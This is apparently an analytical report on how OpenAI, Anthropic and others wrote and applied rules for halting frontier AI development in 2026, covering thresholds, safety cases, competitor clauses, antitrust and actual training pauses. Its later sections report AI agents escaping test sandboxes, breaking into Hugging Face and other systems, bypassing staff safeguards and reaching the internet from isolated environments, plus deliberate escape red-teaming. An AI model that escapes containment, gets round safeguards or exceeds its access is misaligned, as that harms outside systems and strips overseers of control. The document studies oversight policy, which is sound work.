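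Because the standard only has to be "specified", the halt, read literally, could end when OpenAI finished writing it, before anyone had met it. The framework also says that a Critical system must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. This is stricter, but it also depends on the company's own judgement. METR wanted a pause to last until the protective measures were good enough.

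OpenAI would rate a model Critical for self-improvement if it were a superhuman research agent, or if it produced a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. The second criterion, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, could trigger a halt only after months of very rapid progress. To stop in time, the company would have to rely on the first, and people could argue at length over whether a research agent is superhuman. In a separate post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", but it did not define "safely" either.

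### The first Critical model

When OpenAI wrote the 2025 version of the framework, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one. But by 7 August 2026 it suspected that Astra was Critical, and on 18 August it was still announcing the update. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was "rewriting the whole thing". OpenAI wrote, more mildly, that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment.

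On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the finding. According to its *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first model the company had designated Critical. It received the designation because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* observed that the threshold had been theoretical until then.

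OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra. It began moving the work into more secure environments and extended its monitoring requirement from RL training and evaluations to every use of the model with tools. Workloads that hadn't yet moved stayed paused, but some training and testing already met the new requirements and went ahead. The company's largest training run restarted on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

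One could read this as compliance. Between 7 August and 1 September OpenAI knew only that Astra might be Critical, and by the time it was sure, it had specified stronger safeguards. A sceptic could reply that the company wrote the standard while it was already developing the model, and then judged for itself that the standard was good enough. Both readings fit the framework's wording. The instruction to halt probably helped slow the work on Astra, since OpenAI cited the Critical threshold when it explained its restrictions, but the framework was loose enough for the company to comply without a complete halt.

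The threshold had been hypothetical for more than a year before this designation, which also changed OpenAI's plans for the finished model. The company intended to offer Astra first to a limited group, and trained it to be less willing to comply with harmful cyber requests. Amelia Glaese, the OpenAI vice president who oversees safety work, told reporters that the extra security measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work".

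The July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, exposed a gap that a better-written threshold would not have closed. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports, based on the account of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, and the break-in happened during a test. Its 2025 framework had already stated that tests of a model's abilities give a lower bound on what the model can do. A company may acknowledge this in its policy and still decide not to monitor a particular evaluation.

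### Safety cases as a condition for training

OpenAI next asked for a safety case, an argument that the work is safe, before training continued. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a safety case has to be "structured, defensible" and specific to a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. Under a threshold, work continues until someone finds a dangerous capability. A safety case reverses the burden of proof, so work waits until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe.

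On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company believed that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" for this documentation, but doubted that anyone could yet make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that developers did not predict. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

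The guidelines cover only the RL stage, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out, and leave out internal and external deployment. Some set conditions for stopping. Developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested and specify which results would block further progress, since good behaviour that appears only during recognised tests is no real evidence of safety. When monitoring detects a serious problem, the system should alert an on-call person and be able to pause the affected run automatically.

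By early November, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*, the company required every research workload in which a model acts as an agent to have a link to an approved safety case. This rule is much broader than the one proposed in September, because it covers evaluations and other agentic research as well as RL training. A cyber evaluation like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in would presumably need an approved case before it could start. On 18 November OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had already introduced, and wrote that these requirements slow its releases.

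The quality of the approval is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" by its Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open how often that happens. A researcher who needs a safety case to start an experiment has a strong incentive to make it persuasive, and the reviewer is a colleague. Aviation safety cases raise the same concern, but a regulator usually reads them.

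OpenAI said in September that it would let outside organisations evaluate its safety cases for training, internal deployment and external deployment, according to Punto Informatico's Italian report *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. They could also examine important safeguards, test dangerous capabilities and investigate critical misalignment incidents. Several assessments could run in parallel and might take weeks or months. If an outside evaluator found a flaw in a safety case that OpenAI's own staff had missed or played down, the company would have a reason to stop. But OpenAI would not necessarily have to wait for the evaluator's findings, and waiting months would be difficult if it wanted to continue a training run that week.

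The link between safety cases and OpenAI's central stopping system is promising because it connects a written rule to the machines. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the 35-second limit runs from the decision to intervene, and making that decision may take much longer. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* noted that the company has not disclosed how often it has used the system to end a job, or how many of those interventions were false alarms. Those numbers would be far better evidence of OpenAI's ability to stop than another version of its policy.

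### Which promises have legal force

California and the European Union have turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal requirements. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must explain how they assess the risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and they have 30 days to publish and justify any material change to the framework. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

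SB 53 doesn't set any threshold or require a company to pause, but it makes a company answerable for whatever it has written. That gives a careful company's promises some force, but vague promises are hard to violate. The law may therefore encourage lawyers to keep them vague.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of the Californian and European rules. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The newer document uses a much lower bar for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Its highest tier for cyber capabilities has almost the same definition as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level.

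But the explicit instruction to halt development at that level is in the Preparedness Framework. Under the governance framework, if the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk enough. That framework refers to development as something the company may approve once the risk is acceptable. It mainly applies to released models, and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get round the company's oversight. Because OpenAI has named the governance framework as its framework under SB 53, its duty not to release a dangerous model probably has firmer legal backing in California than its promise to stop training one.

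The European rules cover more of the development process. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories agree to proceed with developing, selling or using one of the most capable models only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks, and they may have to restrict or withdraw the model. Of the commitments with any legal weight, this is the closest to the Seoul clause. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

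Even here, the company judges what is acceptable by criteria it wrote itself. The European Commission can disagree, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Amodei wants governments to have more power than SB 53 gives California. Under the legislation he proposed in November, companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test it. Regulators could block training, internal deployment and commercial release. California's officials cannot block any of these. If a company there decides that its own threshold allows a training run to continue, the state can ask whether the company followed its framework, but it cannot order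 the run to stop on the grounds that the threshold was too high.

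## Clauses that loosen the promise when rivals advance

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all qualified their safety promises with a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards or its duty to stop because of what rivals do. A company that may resume work as soon as a rival catches up has promised far less than one that must wait until its safeguards are ready. The companies have a serious argument for these clauses, but whether it holds depends on how much the dangers posed by competing developers overlap and on how rivals respond.

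### What the clauses allow

OpenAI added its clause to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It covers the possibility that another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, which could raise the risk to the world and reduce how much harm OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

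These conditions are fairly demanding, since a rumour about a rival's secret model would not be enough and relaxing safeguards quietly would break the policy. Their weak point is that they could let safeguards fall almost to a rival's level. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI normally requires an 8. If a careless rival is at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be the more protective of the two. Only its own judgement about overall risk would keep it above that.

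The clause covers safeguards and does not mention OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level. But the halt ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards, so lowering the standard for safeguards would presumably shorten the pause. In ordinary reviews, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce this publicly, so a rival's carelessness could make a release easier to approve without anyone invoking the clause.

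Anthropic's provision has grown broader over time. In 2023 the company envisaged substantially loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if any other frontier developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because the extra risk Anthropic added would be small. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the American government. The duty to pause still applied unless Anthropic invoked this exception.

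Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made the exception for advancing rivals the default. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". The remaining duty to delay, set out in an appendix, applies only to a "highly capable" model, which in that version meant one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

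Under the appendix, Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments and it cannot yet match them. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

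An ordinary race falls outside these cases. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals, one of them careless, reach highly capable models within a few months of one another. Anthropic has no clear lead, and its competitors are not all careful, so the appendix does not oblige it to wait. This is probably the most likely situation. Mathur reports that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If so, a lead large enough to trigger the duty would be rare.

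OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises also differ in what happens when the companies don't know what their rivals are doing. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has been careless before it relaxes anything, so its normal safeguards stay in place when it is unsure. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence of its own lead or strong evidence that its rivals are safe, so when it is unsure it may not have to delay at all. Such uncertainty will be common because companies keep unreleased models secret, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information and have to use its best judgement.

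Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. The April revision added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, redefined "highly capable". A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon still needs safeguards, but the appendix does not provide for delaying it unless it also meets this definition.

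If Anthropic relies on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its published risk report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to continue, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the directors.

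People disagreed about how much the rewrite had changed. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the LessWrong forum, one participant recalled that an earlier explanation of such policies had focused on government action and discussed escape clauses. Another replied that the same explanation contained a promise to delay "if needed". He conceded that it did not explicitly mention a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception if rivals carried on.

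Google DeepMind made a more general reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if every relevant developer adopted them, and added that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that uniquely enables a catastrophe, so it no longer covers Meta's model once a rival sells one with the same abilities. xAI's limit on restricted queries depends only on its own model's answers, so a careless rival would not affect whether the model meets it.

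### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic justified its rewrite mainly by a collective action problem, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, because the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. One of its executives told TIME, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic loosened its promise in anticipation of this situation, which it says "has not yet arisen", a phrase it kept in the July version.

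In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process by which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Institute's view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider deliberation. The Institute also warned that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

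Felstead, a legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, agrees that one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish little. He points to the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked all laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident the others would follow.

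This argument assumes that most of the danger would remain if one company stopped, and that its rivals would not slow down in response. If either assumption is wrong, a lone pause could achieve a lot.

### An example with numbers

Imagine two companies, A and B, and 1,000 ways the next few years might go. A's models would cause a catastrophe in 100 of these futures, and so would B's. The figures are for easy arithmetic and are not estimates.

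The two sets of 100 futures can overlap, because in some futures either company's models would be enough for the same disaster, such as an attack by a terrorist group that would use whichever model it could get. If the overlap is 90, a catastrophe happens in 110 futures (100 + 100 − 90) when both companies continue, and in 100 when A stops and B carries on as before. A has then given up a great deal to prevent a catastrophe in 10 futures out of 1,000, or one percentage point of risk. If the overlap is only 10, a catastrophe happens in 190 futures when both companies continue, and A prevents 90 of those catastrophes by stopping.

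B might respond by slowing down, because A's decision alarms B's staff, its board or the government. It might instead take more risks, perhaps because it has won A's customers and hired A's researchers. The table shows how many catastrophes A's decision prevents or adds in each case.

| | B carries on as before (100 catastrophes) | B takes more risks (120) | B halves its risk (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
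| Overlap of 90 (110 if neither stops) | 10 avoided | 10 added | 60 avoided |
| Overlap of 10 (190 if neither stops) | 90 avoided | 70 avoided | 140 avoided |

Anthropic fears that stopping would make the world more dangerous. In the example, that happens only when A's and B's risks overlap heavily and B also becomes more reckless. More generally, A's stopping backfires if it raises B's risk by more than the part of A's risk that does not overlap with B's.

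Lost influence counts here too, because losing A's safety research increases the risk from B's models if that research would have made them safer. But a company that stops training new models does not have to stop its safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thought pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By his account, a company that paused now would have plenty to study. It might still gradually lose influence over rivals and governments, since they may pay less attention to a company with older models.

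The example also leaves out time. If A is a year ahead, B's dangerous models do not exist yet, so for that year A's risks don't overlap with B's. Anthropic's policy fits this case well because it requires a delay only while the company has a lead. It fits less well once B catches up. A's pause then avoids less risk, but how much less depends on whether the two companies' models pose the same dangers.

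### Which dangers overlap

The misuse risks from different unprotected models probably overlap a lot. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it, so a second unprotected model adds little risk. It still adds some, because the first might be expensive, refuse certain requests or be withdrawn.

Loss of control is different because each time a company trains or tests a powerful model, that model may do something nobody intended, and a rival's restraint does not prevent it. OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in by not running the test that led to it, whatever its rivals were doing. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in separate incidents, so those risks added to OpenAI's. The risks may still overlap, because companies use similar training methods and a flaw in a shared method could affect all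 of them.

Competitor clauses would be easier to defend if they applied only to misuse, but OpenAI's clause covers whole areas of capability, including AI self-improvement. If OpenAI applied the clause's condition about overall risk honestly, it would rule out most relaxations where the danger is loss of control. Anthropic's appendix has no equivalent condition. Its remaining duty to delay concerns models that could automate AI research, where loss of control is a central worry. That duty ends when a rival gets close, even though a second company with such a model may add nearly as much risk as the first.

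The argument has another problem when every company uses it. Suppose each of five companies has models that cause a catastrophe in 100 possible futures. Of those, 90 are common to all five companies and 10 are unique to each, so a catastrophe happens in 140 futures in total. Each company correctly calculates that it would avoid only 10 by stopping alone, and carries on. If they all stopped, they would avoid all 140, but no company counts the 90 shared futures as its responsibility.

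Stopping prevents more catastrophes as more rivals stop. If four of the five companies have already stopped, the fifth avoids 100 catastrophes by joining them. A clause that followed this logic would become stricter each time a rival stopped. Anthropic's clause becomes stricter only when every relevant competitor can make a strong case for safety, so one careless company can release Anthropic from the duty even if three others have stopped. Each company is also likely to think that it is the careful one, and Felstead observes that if all of them think so, all of them will continue.

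The events of 2026 offer only a little evidence of how rivals respond to one another. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported in August that OpenAI had paused some work days after Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Anthropic initially said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to stop. In September, by contrast, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Companies seem readier to copy a rival's openness to inspection than a halt, which costs more.

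Amodei's own strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "Race to the Top", depends on rivals responding. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He describes these effects as very strong and thinks they work to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead. If he is right, a lone pause might influence rivals more than the June essay suggested. He could reply that a pause is far harder to copy than a hiring advantage, and that the influence would fade as the company fell behind.

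### Amodei's exception and his critics

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but his November promise that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in building AI safely does not depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic lost confidence in its methods while a careless competitor was equally advanced, the company's policy would not require it to delay, but under Amodei's essay it would stop altogether. Amodei does not explain how he would weigh his fear of authoritarian states building AI first, which would be as strong then as it is now.

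The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the exception would ever apply. He finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he thinks the company would notice if it couldn't, and then stop. He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. He suspects Amodei would oppose one, which would mean that his real objection is not that rivals would overtake Anthropic. Amodei's answer would help outsiders judge the competitor clauses, because a company that would refuse a pause even if every rival joined can't blame its rivals for not pausing.

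In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and thinks the industry should not police itself. He notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. That is awkward for a policy in which the company decides whether it has a significant lead, because Anthropic has good reason to emphasise its lead to investors but might have to delay if it did so in a risk report.

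Others consider the whole approach too weak. Häggström calls for companies to stop unilaterally, which rules out a competitor clause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would impose such a ban. A legal ban would bind every American company at once, so none could refuse to stop on the grounds that the others would continue.

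According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary, Amodei wants mandatory rules like those for aviation and medicines, rather than voluntary restraint. He argues that a single company that does not comply could endanger the public. This supports regulation, but it also weakens the case for competitor clauses. If one reckless company can endanger everyone, one company that stops being reckless can remove a danger that its rivals' caution would not have removed.

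### Pausing together

A competitor clause would not apply if all the leading developers stopped on the same terms. In its June essay, the Anthropic Institute said that Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. According to Felstead, a coordinated pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree to stop in the same circumstances, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle what starts and ends the pause and who adjudicates.

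In July 2026 the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* gave the industry a term, "pacing," for something less demanding than a pause. According to Axios, the frontier companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it together. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described pacing as companies taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than observing a fixed delay. Amodei wrote in September that it does not mean halting model training or technical progress. A company could therefore support the letter and still reject every kind of pause.

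Amodei's September plan called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, followed by efforts to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He described embedded evaluators as the main way to verify that companies kept to such limits. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

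The legal difficulty is American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they automatically condemn a few kinds, including, classically, agreements to limit output. A coordinated pause looks a lot like such an agreement, because competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products.

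Arguing that a pause was for safety might not protect a company from antitrust liability. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about frontier AI, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even when federal enforcers choose not to.

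*Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which failed tests trigger pauses. The scheme could take several forms, and the legal risk depends on which one companies use. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but nothing obliges them to pause. A formal contract between the companies carries the most risk. It would be easier to defend an arrangement in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses, although one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

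The central difficulty Felstead identifies is that the features that make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating, also help to prove an illegal agreement. A pause that the companies could trust would therefore carry the greatest legal risk.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation, including joint safety testing and information sharing. In March 2026, a follow-up article in Lawfare suggested that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance that they will assess good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Guidance would reduce the risk from federal enforcers but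 would not stop private lawsuits.

Legislation would solve more of the problem. If the law required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon. The law Amodei proposed in November would have much the same effect, since regulators could block training and deployment. Such a law would bind only American companies, so the argument about Chinese rivals would remain.

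A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A ceiling on ability is easier to accept than a pause, because no company has to stop until its models get near the limit. But every leading developer would still have to observe it. If one company stopped at the ceiling and a rival went past it, the first company would be in the situation OpenAI wrote its competitor clause for, though it is not clear whether that clause would apply.

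Anthropic has not settled its position on the pace of development either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company's October roadmap treats the speed of research as a policy question separate from rules for dangerous models. The framework is due the same month Anthropic plans to begin its postponed pretraining.

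## Training halts of 2026

Although competitor clauses let a company continue when its rivals do, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for safety reasons in 2026, and neither made its stop depend on the other. In August Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

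The halts ranged from removing staff access to a single model to suspending most tool use by OpenAI's best models. Other work continued each time, and press reports often disagreed about what had stopped, when, or why.

### A model taken back from OpenAI's staff

In July OpenAI disclosed that it had cut off staff access to its model for long-running tasks after the model bypassed safeguards, and that it had since restored limited access. IT Brief New Zealand reported that access had returned several weeks before the disclosure, and that OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since.

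OpenAI made the first version of its new controls deliberately conservative, and later adjusted them to interrupt work less often. Any monitoring system needs such adjustments, but pressure to loosen controls is likely to build after a halt because staff notice needless interruptions and not the failures that strict controls prevent.

The restriction applied to one model, and staff could presumably keep using others. It is weak evidence about training, since a company can stop its staff from using a model and still train the next one.

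### OpenAI's summer halts

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. (A container is an isolated package in which software runs.) *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents had broken out of a controlled test and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services.

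In the weeks that followed, OpenAI stopped several things that news reports tended to merge into one:

- It stopped running frontier models with code execution or internet-connected tools in its research clusters, though it restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly.
- It halted RL training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release.
- It held its largest planned RL run until 28 August.
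- From 7 August, it stopped work on Astra and on cyber models until each workload had moved to a more secure environment. Many workloads were still waiting on 18 August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

OpenAI's post of 18 August gives the length of the RL pause but not its start and end dates. The post uses the past tense and lists the pause among steps OpenAI had already taken. The two weeks therefore most likely fell between 20 July and 18 August, and the public learned of the pause when it was over or nearly over. ABC News, however, wrote that day that the company "would pause" some training, which implied that the pause had not yet begun. The hold on the largest run lasted at most 39 days if it began no earlier than the container shutdown. OpenAI called that run "planned", so the hold may have delayed its start rather than interrupted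 it.

Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued throughout, according to Forlini. OpenAI wrote in September that the RL pause "did not halt all research".

The reason for the RL pause is less clear. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September it described the pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident, and as an example of its commitment to slow or stop work that posed an unacceptable risk. Both statements can be true, since one is about the safeguards and the other about the pause. The incident and a worrying forecast about Astra came within three weeks of each other, and outsiders can't tell whether the forecast alone would have led OpenAI to pause.

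Forlini called this the first time that OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. That is true only if withdrawing the long-horizon model from staff doesn't count as pausing development. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* later counted the September halt as the second pause in three months, which treats everything OpenAI stopped in the summer as one pause.

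### The halt of 20 September

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training reached a public chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported a week later. At that point, OpenAI had not resumed training the model involved.

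This halt probably affected more of the company's work than the summer halts did. Agents work through tools, so a broad stop to tool use interrupts training runs and also takes the best models away from the researchers who rely on them. Lifland's estimates suggest that the researchers' loss of access matters more than postponing a large run.

Accounts differ on when the halt began, but OpenAI's own figures point to 20 September. The company resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), a Brazilian report, also dates the incident to 20 September. Singh's Reuters bulletin, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates it to 2 September. OpenAI updated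 its report on the incident on 25 September, which could also be mistaken for the start date.

A halt that began on 2 September and lasted 11 days would have ended on the 13th, so the bulletin's start date is probably missing a zero and should read 20 September. A halt that began on the 25th would have lasted only six days. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and everything else afterwards, so the wider halt may have begun some hours later, or even the next day.

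The Associated Press story that KQED carried linked the halt to agents that had probed American government websites in unexpected ways. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) used OpenAI's incident report to trace the halt to the separate escape on 20 September. OpenAI gave the same explanation in October, so TechSpot is very probably right.

During the halt, OpenAI looked for other ways out of its research environments by having teams of its own agents try to escape, with code and hints from its researchers. The agents got out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also communicated across boundaries that should have kept them apart. At least some agents were therefore running with tools while most such work was stopped, though it is unclear which models they used.

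After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had cut many of the connections between its research systems and the internet, but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

OpenAI restarted training under a new rule that its frontier models train without internet access. It intends to keep the rule until it judges its safeguards adequate. The models practise on stored copies of web pages instead. Exame noted that the infrastructure is not physically disconnected, because it needs some connections to operate. OpenAI announced the halt and the new rule on 23 October, when the rule had been in force for twice as long as the halt had lasted.

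OpenAI spent its two-week RL pause hardening its research environments and attacking them to find flaws, and let its largest run go ahead on 28 August. Twenty-three days later, in September, a model escaped again. By METR's standard, a pause should last until the protective measures are good enough, and in hindsight the August measures weren't. According to Exame, OpenAI had acknowledged that it should have reacted sooner to containment failures.

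In September, OpenAI took 11 days to find weaknesses in services that it had deliberately left connected. An equally thorough search in July or August would probably have found some of them. It would be unfair to expect a developer to find every flaw during a halt, though, and OpenAI concedes that future models may find gaps it has missed.

### Anthropic's summer stop and its postponed run

Anthropic initially said in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. On 31 August, after discovering that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. An RL environment is a setting in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, so a company can close the riskiest ones and keep training in the others.

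The postponement of pretraining from November to January involved no such incident. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before using significant algorithmic advances in training, it is also checking that they are safe and that staff can still monitor the resulting models.

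Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely before it began moving the 100 or more that Amodei announced in November, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Many of them came from the RL, pretraining and inference teams. These moves are a more convincing sign of a change in priorities than the dates, because a company can easily reschedule a run, but engineers who are fixing security flaws aren't building the next model.

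Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei says in a note to his essay that this will make up for some, but far from all, of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Lifland estimated that the halt would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The two claims may still be compatible, since Amodei may mean the date of Anthropic's next model, while Lifland was estimating when AI in general becomes dangerous.

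The length of the delay is also uncertain, ranging from six weeks (20 November to 1 January) to 13 weeks (1 November to 31 January). When Amodei published the essay on 30 November, at most about four weeks had passed since the original start date, so even the shortest possible delay had not ended.

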